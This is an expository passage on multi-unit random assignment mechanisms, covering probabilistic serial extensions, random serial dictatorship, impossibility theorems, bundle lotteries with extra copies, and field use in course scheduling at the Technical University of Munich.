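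Suppose there is one good course and one good room, and the alternatives are worth nothing. Ann values the good course at 3 and the good room at 1, while Bob values them at 1 and 3. If the university runs a separate lottery for each market, each student has a 50% chance of getting each good item and expects a value of 2. If Ann asks for priority in courses and Bob in rooms, each gets the item they value more, which is worth 3 to them. Ann has no reason to pretend to prefer the room, since she would then tie with Bob in both markets and expect only 2.

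This doesn't require anyone to rank all combinations of courses and rooms. When students agree on which courses and rooms are best and differ only in which market matters more to them, everyone does at least as well in expectation as under two separate lotteries, and some do better. If students respond to each other's signals as well as they can and no ties need a random draw, the result is also Pareto efficient.

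However, honest signals aren't always optimal. Suppose Ann and two other students compete for the good course and the good room, and Ann now values the course at 3 and the room at 2. The other two both ask for priority in courses. If Ann does the same, all three tie in both markets, and her expected value is a third of 5, or about 1.67. If she asks for priority in rooms instead, she is certain to get the good room, worth 2.

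## Probabilistic serial with several items each

All agents eat at once under PS, so nobody picks first as in a draft, which makes it seem a natural way to share out several items fairly. Kojima showed that PS stays ordinally efficient and envy-free when each agent receives K items, but loses its weak protection against lying. He also proved that no other mechanism can have all three properties.

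Agents again report only a ranking of individual items. One lottery now dominates another if, for every r, it gives the agent at least as many of her top r items in expectation. The dominating lottery gives her at least as much expected utility if her values are additive, but it may not if some items are complements. Kojima himself called the additivity assumption restrictive, as Okumura (2025) notes in *Equal Treatment of Equals and Efficiency in Probabilistic Assignments*.

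### Eating one item at a time

The simplest extension only changes when eating stops, from time 1 to time K. At time K, each agent has K units and all nK items are gone.

Suppose two agents each receive two of four items. Agent 1 ranks them a, b, c, d and agent 2 ranks them b, c, a, d.

- From time 0 to 1, agent 1 eats a and agent 2 eats b.
- Agent 1 would like b next, but it is gone, so both agents eat c, which runs out at time 3/2.
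- Both eat d until time 2.

Agent 1 gets all of a, agent 2 gets all of b, and each agent gets half of c and half of d.

With two agents, we don't need the clock, because both always finish at the same moment and then start fresh items. In each round, both agents name their favorite remaining item. If they name different items, each gets the one she named, and if they name the same item, they split it equally.

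The proofs that probabilistic serial is efficient and envy-free when each agent gets one item work unchanged when each gets several, because agents still start eating an item only after every item they prefer has run out.

A lottery can also implement the resulting table. We give each agent K rows, one for what she eats in each unit of time, and each row adds up to 1. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem then applies to the larger table, and each draw gives her one item from each of her rows. In the example, agent 1 gets item a and either c or d.

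This way of drawing also makes every allocation in the lottery EF1 if values are additive. The argument is the same as for a draft, with units of time in place of rounds.

### Why waiting can pay

Now suppose agent 1 reports b, a, c, d. Both agents eat b, which runs out at time 1/2. Agent 1 then eats a while agent 2 eats c, and both items run out at time 3/2. The agents then share d as before.

| Agent 1's expected number of | Honest report | Reports b first |
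|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 |
| a or b | 1 | 3/2 |
| a, b or c | 3/2 | 3/2 |

The lie gives agent 1 half of b instead of half of c and leaves the rest of her allocation unchanged, so she gains under all additive values that fit her ranking. If she values a and b almost equally and places no value on the other items, her expected value rises by nearly 50%.

Agent 1 can safely leave a for later because agent 2 won't start eating it until b and c are gone. Students in the Harvard draft gained in the same way, by postponing courses that would not fill up. When each agent gets only one item, an agent who delays eating her favorite can't get all of it, because eating stops at time 1 and a whole item takes a full unit of time to eat.

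The difference also appears if we replace each agent with two people who each want one item. If all four are honest, the two with agent 1's ranking each get half of a, a quarter of c and a quarter of d. If those two both report b first, each gets half of a, a quarter of b and a quarter of d, which is better for both. PS protects against a lie by one of them but not against a joint lie, and an agent who receives two items can do the equivalent of a joint lie on her own.

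*Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments in which the share of profiles where some agent could gain by lying rose with the number of items per agent, to about 99%. This share includes profiles where a lie helps only under particular values, as well as those where a lie dominates honesty.

Aziz and colleagues proved that finding a false report that raises an agent's expected value is NP-hard in general, even if she knows everyone's ranking. She can find her best report efficiently if there are only two agents or if she compares lotteries lexicographically. An agent who knows nothing about the others and wants to protect herself against the worst case should report honestly, because in the worst case everyone shares her ranking and no lie helps.

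### Eating K items at once

Che and Kojima briefly described a different extension in 2010, in which each agent eats her K favorite available items simultaneously, eating each one at a speed of one unit per unit of time. They assumed that every agent would always have K items to eat, so that everything would be gone at time 1. Aziz (2014) pointed out in *Random assignment with multi-unit demands* that fewer than K items may be left before time 1. He completed the definition by having everyone eat all the remaining items when that happens.

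With the same two agents and honest reports:

- Agent 1 eats a and b, while agent 2 eats b and c. Item b runs out at time 1/2.
- Half of a and half of c are left. Both agents now eat both of them, and they run out at time 3/4.
- Only d is left, and the agents share it until time 5/4.

Agent 1 no longer gains by reporting b, a, c, d, since she would eat the same two items at every moment under either report. But she ends up with 1/4 of c while agent 2 has 1/4 of a. Agent 1 prefers a to c, and agent 2 prefers c to a, so both would benefit from swapping these shares.

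The table compares the shares with those under RSD and under uniform division, which gives every agent 1/n of each item.

| | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform division | 1/2 of each item | 1/2 of each item |
| RSD | a, 1/2 of b, 1/2 of d | c, 1/2 of b, 1/2 of d |
| One at a time, honest | a, 1/2 of c, 1/2 of d | b, 1/2 of c, 1/2 of d |
| One at a time, agent 1 reports b first | a, 1/2 of b, 1/2 of d | c, 1/2 of b, 1/2 of d |
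| Two at once, honest | 3/4 of a, 1/2 of b, 1/4 of c, 1/2 of d | 1/4 of a, 1/2 of b, 3/4 of c, 1/2 of d |

The missed trade arises because agents start on lower-ranked items too early. When b runs out, agent 1 begins to eat c although she prefers a, which is still there. Agent 2 begins to eat a although c is still there. This can't happen when agents eat one item at a time.

Choosing a different lottery can't avoid the loss either. In any allocation where agent 2 gets a, agent 1 holds two of the other three items, so she has at least one of b and c. She would trade either for a, and agent 2 would accept, so the allocation is inefficient. Agent 2 gets a with probability 1/4, so one draw in four must be inefficient. RSD never produces an inefficient allocation in this way, even though it is not ordinally efficient.

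In return, an agent can no longer wait to eat an item and still get all of it. Aziz showed that she gets all of an item only if she lists it among her K favorites. If she starts on it late and still gets all of it, nobody else eats any of it, so the others must have K other items to eat for as long as it lasts. Everyone then eats at full speed and finishes at time 1. But because she started the item late, she would still be eating it after time 1, which is a contradiction.

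Aziz concludes that eating K at once is weakly strategyproof, meaning that no lie yields a lottery that strictly dominates the honest one. The proof has a gap because it relies on a stronger claim, that honesty always gives an agent the best lottery when she compares lotteries first by her share of her favorite item, then by her share of her second favorite, and so on. This claim fails in the example above if agent 1 reports a, d, b, c. She then eats a and d while agent 2 eats b and c, so all four items run out at time 1, and agent 1 gets all of a instead of the 3/4 she gets by being honest.

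This lie doesn't refute weak strategyproofness. It gives agent 1 only one of her top three items, compared with 3/2 on average if she is honest, so it helps her only if she cares mostly about item a. None of her other lies here gives her a lottery that dominates the honest one either. The conclusion may well be correct, but it needs a different proof.

The mechanism's other properties depend on agents eating exactly K items at once. If no two agents share any of their K favorites, everyone gets her ideal bundle, but this could fail if agents ate K + 1 items at once. If they ate K − 1, lying could again dominate reporting truthfully.

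### Why no mechanism can do better

Kojima proved that when each agent receives more than one item, no mechanism is ordinally efficient, envy-free and weakly strategyproof. *Impossibilities for probabilistic assignment* (Aziz and Kasajima, 2017) shows that the impossibility remains when envy-freeness, arguably a demanding condition, is replaced with two much milder ones, neutrality and anonymity. These require that the outcome not depend on the names of the items or the agents, respectively.

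The proof uses the same two agents. It begins with two other pairs of reports, for which the requirements leave only one possible outcome:

| Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 reports | Agent 1 must get | Agent 2 must get |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | b, a, c, d | a, 1/2 of c, 1/2 of d | b, 1/2 of c, 1/2 of d |
| b, a, c, d | b, c, a, d | a, 1/2 of b, 1/2 of d | c, 1/2 of b, 1/2 of d |

In the first row, swapping a with b and agent 1 with agent 2 leaves the reports unchanged. The agents must therefore share c and d equally, and agent 1's share of a must equal agent 2's share of b. If agent 1 had some of b, agent 2 would have the same amount of a, and they would trade. So agent 1 gets all of a and agent 2 gets all of b. The second row follows in the same way from swapping a with c instead.

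Now suppose the true rankings are a, b, c, d for agent 1 and b, c, a, d for agent 2. Both rank d last, and together they receive all three other items. At least one of them therefore expects no more than 3/2 of those items when both report honestly.

1. Suppose this is agent 1. If she reports b, a, c, d, she gets all of a and half of b, by the second row. That is the largest possible share of her favorite item and 3/2 of her top two, so honesty can't give her more at any rank.
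2. The lie therefore dominates honesty unless honesty already gives her exactly the same shares. Weak strategyproofness requires that it does, which leaves agent 2 with c and half each of b and d.
3. But agent 2 can report b, a, c, d. By the first row, she then gets all of b and half each of c and d. She has gained half of her favorite item in exchange for half of her second choice, so this lie dominates honesty.

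If agent 2 instead expects no more than 3/2, the same argument applies with the roles reversed. She must get b and half each of c and d, and agent 1 then gains by reporting b first. In either case, one agent can misreport and get an outcome that dominates the one she gets by reporting truthfully. Aziz and Kasajima extend the theorem to more agents and to larger K.

The argument also proves Kojima's theorem for two agents with two items each. In the first row, both agents have the same top two items and the same top three, so envy-freeness requires them to receive equal total shares of the top two and equal total shares of the top three. They therefore receive equal shares of c and d, as we previously derived from anonymity and neutrality, and efficiency again determines the rest of the allocation. The argument for the second row is similar.

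Neither theorem implies the other, because anonymity and neutrality don't rule out envy. Aziz and Kasajima illustrate this with a perverse version of RSD in which each agent takes her K worst remaining items. This mechanism is anonymous and neutral. But if agent 1 ranks four items a, b, c, d and agent 2 ranks them b, d, c, a, agent 1 always gets d, agent 2 always gets a, and each also gets either b or c with equal probability. Each would prefer the other's lottery.

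### Giving up one requirement

If we drop one of the four requirements, a known mechanism usually satisfies the other three:

- Without ordinal efficiency, RSD works, and it is fully strategyproof.
- Without anonymity, a serial dictatorship with a fixed order works.
- Without weak strategyproofness, PS with one item at a time works.

Nobody knows whether dropping neutrality would help. Aziz and Kasajima considered the obvious non-neutral rules. If agents eat some items faster than others, eating one item at a time is still not weakly strategyproof, and eating K at once is still not efficient. Assigning certain items before the rest may also make the result inefficient.

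The published paper, which combines Aziz's work with an independent paper by Kasajima, includes a second theorem. This theorem uses a weaker fairness requirement, that agents with the same ranking get the same lottery, but full strategyproofness. Full strategyproofness means that an honest report gives a lottery that dominates or equals the one from any lie. These two requirements are also incompatible with ordinal efficiency. Bogomolnaia and Moulin had proved the same for one item each, but only with four or more agents, whereas two agents are enough when each gets several items.

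The proof again uses four items and two agents, and changes one report at a time:

1. Both report a, b, c, d. Each must get half of every item.
2. Agent 2 changes her report to b, a, c, d. Strategyproofness fixes her total share of a and b, and her shares of c and d, since a change there would make one of the two reports a profitable lie. Efficiency then gives a to agent 1 and b to agent 2.
3. Agent 1 changes her report to a, c, b, d. She must keep all of a. If she got any of b, her total share of a and b would exceed 1, and she would have gained from this report in step 2. So nothing changes.
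4. Agent 2 changes her report back to a, b, c, d. Her total share of a and b is still 1, and she still gets half each of c and d. Agent 1's favorite is a whether she reports a, b, c, d or a, c, b, d, so she must get the same share of it as in step 1, which is half. Everyone therefore gets half of every item again.

But agent 1 now ranks c above b, and agent 2 ranks b above c. They would gladly trade, so the outcome is inefficient.

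A third theorem concerns the one-item problem and uses the earlier idea of replacing each agent with two people. With four or more agents, no anonymous, neutral and ordinally efficient mechanism can prevent groups from lying together to get every member a dominant lottery. PS therefore isn't the only mechanism vulnerable to two people lying together.

Okumura proposes another mechanism that also lets agents rank bundles in any way. The planner places agents with the same preferences next to each other in the order, runs a serial dictatorship, and then shuffles the bundles within each group of identical agents. The result is ordinally efficient and treats identical agents equally, but it is easy to manipulate. Suppose agent 1 ranks four items a, b, c, d and picks first, and agent 2 ranks them b, a, c, d. Agent 1 takes {a,b}, leaving {c,d} for agent 2. If agent 2 copies agent 1's ranking, she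 has an even chance of getting {a,b} instead.

### How the mechanisms compare

Aziz compared the two extensions of PS with three other mechanisms, for agents with additive values:

| | Uniform division | Serial dictatorship, fixed order | RSD | PS, one at a time | PS, K at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinally efficient | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Efficient after the draw | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
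| Gives everyone her K favorites if these don't overlap | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Envy-free | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| No agent's lottery is strictly dominated by another's | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Same lottery for agents with the same ranking | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Strategyproof | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Weakly strategyproof | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, but the proof has a gap |

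Uniform division is the simplest envy-free and strategyproof rule, because it ignores the agents' reports. When everyone eats K items at once, every agent with additive values does at least as well as under uniform division. Her worst case is that all the others share her ranking, and then she gets the same allocation under both rules.

The table's entry for RSD depends on how agents compare lotteries, since Hosseini and Larson found RSD envy-free when agents compare them lexicographically. Drawing an order and running RSD is easy, but computing an agent's exact chances is #P-complete, so students can't easily find out their chances. PS calculates these chances directly.

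A planner who expects mostly honest reports has good reason to let agents eat one item at a time. If lying is the main concern, RSD looks better than letting them eat K at once, since it is fully strategyproof and never produces an inefficient allocation. Letting agents eat K at once makes sense mainly if their lotteries must be envy-free.

### Different quotas

*Probabilistic assignment problem with multi-unit demands* (Heo, 2014) extends PS to agents with different quotas. An agent with a quota of three items eats three times as fast as an agent with a quota of one, so all agents finish at the same time.

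Heo proved that this is the only mechanism that satisfies the following four conditions:

- It is ordinally efficient.
- Each agent does at least as well as if she received a share of every item in proportion to her quota.
- If an agent changes her ranking only below a certain item, her shares of that item and everything she ranks above it stay the same. Heo calls this limited invariance.
- It is consistent, so the remaining agents' shares don't change if others leave with theirs.

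Limited invariance is a weak protection against lying. *Probabilistic assignment of objects* (2011), an earlier draft by Heo, notes that every strategyproof mechanism satisfies it. PS satisfies it because an agent's lower choices don't affect the allocation until her higher ones are gone. In our example, agent 1 can't change her shares of a and b by reporting a, b, d, c. But her profitable lie was to move b above a, which limited invariance doesn't cover.

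Heo also found that allowing unequal quotas does not avoid the impossibility in Kojima's theorem. Unless every agent receives exactly one item, no mechanism that is ordinally efficient and weakly strategyproof can satisfy either the proportional guarantee or a version of envy-freeness adjusted for quotas.

### Courses with minimum enrollments

Many courses and projects have a minimum as well as a maximum number of participants. Sandholtz and Tai (2026) adapted PS to such cases in *Random Matching with Minimums*.

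In their example, restated here with courses, three students each take one course. Courses a, b and c have two places each, and a and b each need at least one student. Students 1 and 2 rank the courses a, b, c, and student 3 ranks them c, a, b. If each student took her favorite, b would have no students.

Students 1 and 2 start on a, and student 3 starts on c. By time 2/3 they have used up two places in total, 4/3 in a and 2/3 in c. One place is left, and b needs all of it, so a and c close and everyone eats b for the rest of the time. Students 1 and 2 each get a with probability 2/3, student 3 gets c with probability 2/3, and each student gets b with probability 1/3.

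In general, the mechanism tracks how many places it must hold back to meet the remaining minimums. When only those places are left, every course that has met its minimum closes, even if it isn't full, and each of the others closes when it reaches its minimum. The procedure takes at most 2m + 2 steps with m courses, while an earlier and more general mechanism by Balbuzanov starts from a list of every possible allocation.

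Minimums give students a new reason to lie, because a student who eats an unpopular course early can delay the closing of popular ones. Sandholtz and Tai proved that when each student takes one course, lying this way never gets her a lottery that dominates the one she gets by telling the truth. In that case, their mechanism is ordinally efficient, envy-free and weakly strategyproof, like ordinary PS.

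When each student takes several courses, the mechanism is still ordinally efficient and envy-free but no longer weakly strategyproof. No mechanism can have all three properties here, because Kojima's problem is the special case with no minimums and one place per course. The calculations also become much harder because a student can't take the same course twice, so a course that needs five students needs five different ones who still have room in their schedules. The mechanism must therefore check a condition for every combination of a group of students and a group of courses. Sandholtz and Tai leave open whether a step-by-step procedure exists.

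### How much welfare does PS guarantee?

When each agent gets one item, on average at least half of the agents do at least as well under PS as in any benchmark allocation. Bhalgat and colleagues left open how this guarantee, called the ordinal welfare factor, changes when agents receive bundles, and no later paper appears to have answered the question. The recent efficiency bounds by Garg and colleagues apply only when each agent receives at most one item.

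Some simple calculations, which are not in these papers, partly answer the question for eating one item at a time. Complements rule out any guarantee. Suppose agent 1's favorite bundle is {a,b}, because a is a course and b is its lab, but agent 1 ranks c and d above them as single items. Agent 2's favorite bundle is {c,d}, but agent 2 ranks a and b above them as single items. PS gives {c,d} to agent 1 and {a,b} to agent 2, so neither agent is satisfied when the benchmark gives each their favorite bundle.

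PS looks better without complements. In the instance that was worst for RSD with responsive preferences, all agents have the same lexicographic preferences, and the benchmark gives each of them exactly one of the n best items. Under PS, the agents finish these n items together in the first unit of time. If the planner draws the allocation from separate rows for each unit of time, as described above, every agent gets exactly one of these items and is equally likely to get any of them. With 100 agents who take ten items each, about 50 are satisfied on average, compared with 5.5 under RSD.

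Part of this extends to all rankings. Applying the one-item proof to the first of each agent's K rows shows that, on average, at least half of the agents get an item they like at least as much as the best one in their benchmark bundle. In the instance with 100 agents, at most ten do under RSD.

This falls short of an ordinal welfare factor of one half, because an agent may get the best item in her benchmark bundle but like her other items less than the rest of that bundle. It also doesn't cover agents who care about combinations. They could instead eat shares of whole bundles. *Efficiency, Envy and Incentives* (2025) describes this version of PS as ordinally efficient and envy-free, but a lottery over actual allocations can't always deliver the resulting probabilities.

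## When probabilities over bundles cannot be carried out

If agents eat shares of whole bundles, the mechanism can take complements into account. It produces each agent's probability of getting each bundle, and the planner needs a lottery over allocations that matches those probabilities. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists when each agent gets a single item, but with bundles it may not exist, even for three agents and three items.

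Suppose agent 1 wants {a,b}, agent 2 wants {b,c} and agent 3 wants {a,c}, and each should get her bundle with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. Each item belongs to two of the bundles, so the agents would use it exactly once on average. But any two bundles share an item, so an allocation can give at most one agent her bundle. The three probabilities therefore add up to at most 1 in any lottery over allocations, not the required 3/2. If they are equal, each is at most 1/3.

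One extra copy of each item solves the problem, because the planner can then toss a coin and serve all three agents on heads and nobody on tails.

The same thing can happen when everyone always receives two items and m = nK. Add items d, e and f, and let each agent have a second possible bundle:

| | With probability 1/2 | With probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {a,b} | {d,e} |
| Agent 2 | {b,c} | {e,f} |
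| Agent 3 | {a,c} | {d,f} |

Any assignment of these bundles gives at least two of the three agents bundles from the same column. Those bundles share an item, so no allocation fits the table. With an extra copy of each item, a coin toss between the two columns gives every agent the probabilities in the table.

### When agents value items separately

If values are additive, the planner only has to give each agent each item with the right probability. In the first example, that probability is 1/2 for each of an agent's two items. A coin toss can achieve this with the original supply. On heads, agents 1, 2 and 3 get a, b and c, and on tails they get b, c and a. Each agent always gets one item she wants. With additive values, she likes this as much as a 1/2 chance of getting both, but if she needs both items together, she never gets anything useful.

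Comparing lotteries by the expected number of each item can mislead even when preferences are responsive. Nguyen, Peivandi and Vohra (2014), in *One-Sided Matching with Limited Complementarities*, describe an agent who values two copies of item a at 6, one copy each of a and b at 5, and two copies of b at 2. An equal chance of two a's or two b's gives her one a on average and is worth 4. A 99% chance of one of each, with a 1% chance of two b's, gives her slightly fewer a's on average but is worth 4.97. If we counted only expected items, we would wrongly conclude that the first lottery dominates the second.

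### Quotas that form two hierarchies

Course allocation usually has limits beyond the number of places in each course. Budish, Che and colleagues (*Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, 2013) worked out which limits a lottery over single items can respect exactly. In their model, a constraint sets a minimum and maximum total number of items assigned within a set of agent–item pairs. One constraint might cover all the courses Ann could take, and another all the students who could take a particular course.

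A collection of constraints is a hierarchy if any two of its sets are either disjoint or nested. If we can divide all the constraints into two hierarchies, then every table that meets them on average can be implemented by a lottery that draws only allocations that meet them. Every draw also rounds each constrained total up or down to a neighboring whole number, so a student who expects 2.4 finance courses gets two or three.

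The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem is the case in which one hierarchy contains the rows of the table and the other contains its columns. Each hierarchy can also contain other groups of cells. For example, a student can ask for at most two finance courses, at most three marketing courses and at most four of these in total. A school can admit at most 50 students from each of two districts and at most 80 from the two combined.

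However, limits on subjects can conflict with limits on meeting times. Suppose finance course F1 and marketing course M1 meet at the same time, finance course F2 meets later, and each course has one place. Ann may take only one finance course, and Bob may take only one course in total.

| | F1 | M1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bob | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

This table meets every limit on average and assigns 2.5 places, but it never gives F1 to Bob. No actual allocation that also keeps F1 from Bob can assign more than two places. If Ann takes F1, she can't take anything else, and Bob can take only one course. If she doesn't, F1 stays empty, and only the single places in M1 and F2 remain. Ann's limits for finance and for the first time slot overlap at F1, and neither contains the other.

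Budish and colleagues proved that the two-hierarchy condition is also necessary if every agent and every item has its own constraint. When the condition fails, no lottery exists for some combination of quotas and table, because an odd number of constraints form a ring in which each overlaps the next, as five do in Ann and Bob's case.

Bundles cause the same problem. If each column of the table is a bundle, the supply of item a limits the total across all columns that contain a, and the supply of b does the same for columns that contain b. Both constraints include the column {a,b}, so they overlap. In the first example, the supply constraints for a, b and c form a cycle in which each overlaps the other two.

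### Making the draw itself fairer

When values are additive, many lotteries can implement the same table of probabilities, and some are much fairer than others. Suppose two agents both rank four items in the order a, b, c, d, and each should get every item with probability 1/2. The planner could toss a coin to decide who gets {a,b} and who gets {c,d}. If the items are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, one agent ends up with 7 and the other with 3.

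Budish and colleagues avoid this by adding constraints. For every k, the number of items an agent gets from her top k must equal its expected value, rounded up or down. Here each agent must get exactly one of a and b, so either one agent gets {a,c} and the other {b,d}, or one gets {a,d} and the other {b,c}. Each agent's sets of top items are nested, so the two-hierarchy condition still holds.

This ensures that an agent's total value varies between draws by at most the difference between her most and least valuable items, counting only items she gets with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The guarantee rules nothing out when each agent gets one item, but it becomes more useful as K grows. Suppose two agents split 100 items worth 100, 99, and so on down to 1. If a coin toss decides who gets the best 50, each agent's total can vary by 2,500. With the added constraints, it can vary by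 at most 99.

For PS, the draw can also limit envy. We saw earlier that a lottery over EF1 allocations can implement the PS table if each agent gets one row per unit of eating time. In *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness*, Aziz used this method to answer a question that Freeman, Shah and Vaish had left open, and added worthless items if the number of items wasn't a multiple of n.

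Every allocation drawn this way is the result of a draft in which the order of picks may change from round to round. Within a round, the agents pick in the order their items ran out under PS. If an agent prefers some item to the one she drew, that item had run out before she began eating her own. It therefore belongs to an earlier round or to someone who picks before her in the same round.

In the earlier PS example where agent 1 always gets a and agent 2 always gets b, whoever draws c effectively picks first in the second round.

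A draw can still be inefficient for agents with additive values. If both agents rank the items a, b, c, d, the lottery may give {a,d} to one and {b,c} to the other, and both may want to swap, as we saw earlier. Aziz proved that a lottery cannot always be both envy-free and limited to allocations that are EF1 and Pareto efficient. It is NP-hard to decide whether a given table can be implemented using only such allocations.

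### Eating whole bundles

With complements, the planner needs chances of bundles, and the supply of items may have to be flexible. Nguyen, Peivandi and Vohra (2016), in *Assignment problems with complementarities*, proposed a mechanism for this case, now known as Bundled Probabilistic Serial. It works as follows:

1. Each agent ranks bundles of at most K items.
2. At time 0, each agent starts eating her favorite bundle, which means eating every item in it at a speed of one unit per unit of time.
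3. When an item runs out, every bundle that contains it becomes unavailable. Agents who were eating one of these bundles switch to their best remaining bundle.
4. At time 1, everyone stops. The time an agent spent on a bundle is her chance of getting it.
5. The planner draws an allocation from a lottery that gives exactly these chances and never exceeds the supply of any item by more than K − 1.

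In the six-item example, suppose each agent ranks her first-column bundle highest and her second-column bundle next. Two agents eat each of a, b and c, so these items run out at time 1/2. Each agent then switches to her second bundle, and d, e and f run out at time 1. This produces the table that no actual allocation fits, so the planner needs the extra copies here.

With single items, an agent who starts eating an item continues until it runs out. With bundles, she may stop eating item a because item b in the same bundle has run out, and later return to item a as part of another bundle. The table is still ordinally efficient and envy-free, and the mechanism is weakly strategyproof. Kojima's impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because it concerns agents who compare lotteries by their expected numbers of single items. When the numbers of agents and copies grow together, the possible gain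 from lying disappears.

In such large problems, however, Nguyen and colleagues showed that the outcome approaches that of RSD with bundles, so eating bundles also shares RSD's callousness. In the earlier example with ten popular courses, each with room for 30% of the students, everyone starts by eating the bundle of all ten, which runs out at time 0.3. Each student therefore has a 30% chance of getting all ten courses and otherwise gets none, as under RSD, whereas a draft would give everyone her three favorites. The table is still ordinally efficient because a student who cares only about getting all ten would prefer it to the draft. Eating bundles therefore makes most sense when complements matter a lot.

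### Why K − 1 extra copies are enough

The theorem behind the last step covers any table of bundle probabilities that respects the supply on average, whatever mechanism produced it. The proof shows that, for any weights on the table's entries, some allocation within K − 1 of each supply has a weighted total at least as high as the table's. If the table were not an average of such allocations, some weights would give it a higher total than all of them. The table is therefore an average of such allocations, so a lottery over them can implement it.

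To find the allocation, the planner repeats the following steps:

1. Find a table with the highest weighted total that respects the limits still in force, choosing a corner of the set of possible tables.
2. Fix every entry that equals 0 or 1.
3. If no entry equals 1, find an item whose supply would be exceeded by at most K − 1 even if every remaining bundle containing it were handed out in full. Stop enforcing that item's limit.

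Dropping a limit only adds possibilities, so the weighted total never falls.

A counting argument shows that step 3 always finds an item. At a corner, the number of positive entries equals the number of independent limits that are exactly met. We give each positive entry x one token and divide it, with x going to the entry's agent and (1 − x)/K to each item in its bundle. One token is enough because the bundle has at most K items. Each agent's entries add up to 1, so each agent receives one full token.

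Now suppose no item could be dropped. An item with s copies left would then appear in at least s + K positive entries. If its limit is exactly met, those entries add up to s, so the item receives at least

((s + K) − s)/K = 1

token. The tokens would therefore pay for every limit that is exactly met. For none to be left over, every bundle would need exactly K items and all the limits involved would have to be exactly met. But the item limits would then add up to K times the agent limits, so the limits would not be independent. Either way, the count is contradicted, and some item can be dropped.

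In the three-agent example, each item appears in only two bundles, so handing out both exceeds the item's supply by one, which equals the allowed excess of K − 1. When K = 1, the allowed excess is zero, and the theorem becomes the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem.

### What the extra copies cost

The bound doesn't grow with the number of agents. If students take up to five courses, a course with 20 places may need four more. If the room can't hold them, the planner can run the mechanism as if the course had 16 places and keep four in reserve, although some of these may go unused. This doesn't work for dormitory rooms or other unique items, because holding back the only copy leaves nothing to allocate.

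In the three-agent example, the table is efficient for the official supply but not for the larger supply the lottery sometimes uses. If the extra copies really exist, there are two of each item, which is enough to give everyone her favorite bundle every time, yet the lottery does so only half the time. This matters less when K is small relative to the number of places.

University tutorials fit that description. *Assigning Course Schedules* (Bichler, Merting and Uzunoglu, 2018) reports the first large field use of the mechanism, at the Technical University of Munich. It assigned 1,439 students to tutor groups in the summer of 2017 and 1,778 the following winter. Students needed one group for each of three or four classes and wanted schedules without long gaps. Each group had about 30 places or more, so an excess of at most three students was easy to absorb.

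Ranking every possible schedule by hand would have been impractical, so students entered their preferred days, times and breaks. A program used these to rank the schedules, and students could then adjust the ranking.

Bichler and colleagues also simulated RSD with the same rankings. Bundled Probabilistic Serial did better on every measure they used, including the average rank of students' schedules, but the differences were small, as we might expect in such a large problem. Its main advantage was that it is envy-free, while RSD produced substantial envy. The department has kept using Bundled Probabilistic Serial.

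### When the supply is fixed

Chatterji and Liu (2018), in *Random Assignments of Bundles*, allow no extra copies and also require the planner to assign every item. Their serial dictatorship therefore lets an agent decline an item only while enough later agents remain to take all its copies. RSD with bundles remains strategyproof and easy to implement, but it lacks the ordinal efficiency of the eating mechanism over bundles. That mechanism isn't strategyproof, and sometimes no lottery can implement the probabilities it produces.

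One of their examples has three agents and one copy each of a, b and c. Agent 1 likes {a,b} best, while agents 2 and 3 both like c best. Agent 2's next choice is b, and agent 3's is a. Item c runs out at time 1/2, and a and b run out at time 3/4. Agent 1 thus has a 3/4 chance of {a,b}, and each agent has a 1/4 chance of nothing. But whenever agent 1 gets {a,b}, only c is left, so agent 2 or agent 3 must get nothing. This would have to happen with probability at least 3/4, but their chances of getting nothing add up to only 1/2.

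Chatterji and Liu found one large class of preferences for which both mechanisms work and give the same result. Their example is a housing project with 50 apartments, 50 parking spaces and 30 bicycle spaces for 100 applicants. If each applicant in turn took one of everything left, 30 would get all three items, 20 would get an apartment and a parking space, and 50 would get nothing. If every applicant prefers each of these "critical" bundles to any smaller part of it, both mechanisms hold a lottery for the critical bundles, whatever else the applicants report. The lottery is efficient, strategyproof and fair before the draw, but half the applicants get nothing. If agents may have any preferences and there are at least four critical bundles, no mechanism can be strategyproof, ordinally efficient and envy-free.

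### Repairing the lottery for several types

When each agent receives one item of each type, eating bundles can fail with only two agents. Suppose they share houses a and b and cars c and d:

| | Ranking of bundles | Gets, each with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {a,d}, {a,c}, {b,c}, {b,d} | {a,d} or {b,c} |
| Agent 2 | {a,c}, {a,d}, {b,d}, {b,c} | {a,c} or {b,d} |

If agent 1 gets {a,d}, agent 2 must get {b,c}, which the table never gives her.

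This example also helps explain the earlier theorem that no mechanism can guarantee efficiency, envy-freeness and a table that a lottery can implement. A calculation that is not in the paper shows that the table above dominates every envy-free lottery over actual allocations, but no lottery can implement that table. If we compare only lotteries over actual allocations, giving each agent each of the four bundles with probability 1/4 is both efficient and envy-free in this example. The impossibility therefore arises partly because the theorem's definition of efficiency also compares lotteries with tables that cannot be implemented.

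Guo, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Efficient and Fair Mechanisms for Multi-Type Resource Allocation*, describe LexiPS, a mechanism that avoids this problem when preferences are lexicographic. Each agent ranks the types by importance and ranks the items within each type. The mechanism then runs one phase per type, each lasting one unit of time. In the first phase, each agent eats only items of her most important type, in the second only items of her next most important type, and so on. This gives one table of probabilities per type. The planner can draw from each table separately because the mechanism doesn't require any particular house to go with any particular car.

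Agents 1 and 2 may therefore eat items of different types at the same time. If agent 1 cares most about the house and agent 2 about the car, each can get her favorite item of that type for certain. Running ordinary PS separately for each type would not guarantee this if both agents had the same favorite house and the same favorite car.

LexiPS is weakly strategyproof only if agents are honest about which type matters most to them. Suppose two agents both care most about the house, and they prefer different houses but the same car. If they are honest, each gets her favorite house and a 1/2 chance of that car. If agent 1 instead says that the car matters more, she gets it in the first phase, while agent 2 eats her own favorite house. Agent 1's favorite house is still available in the second phase, so she gets both for certain.

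### Limits on what agents can use together

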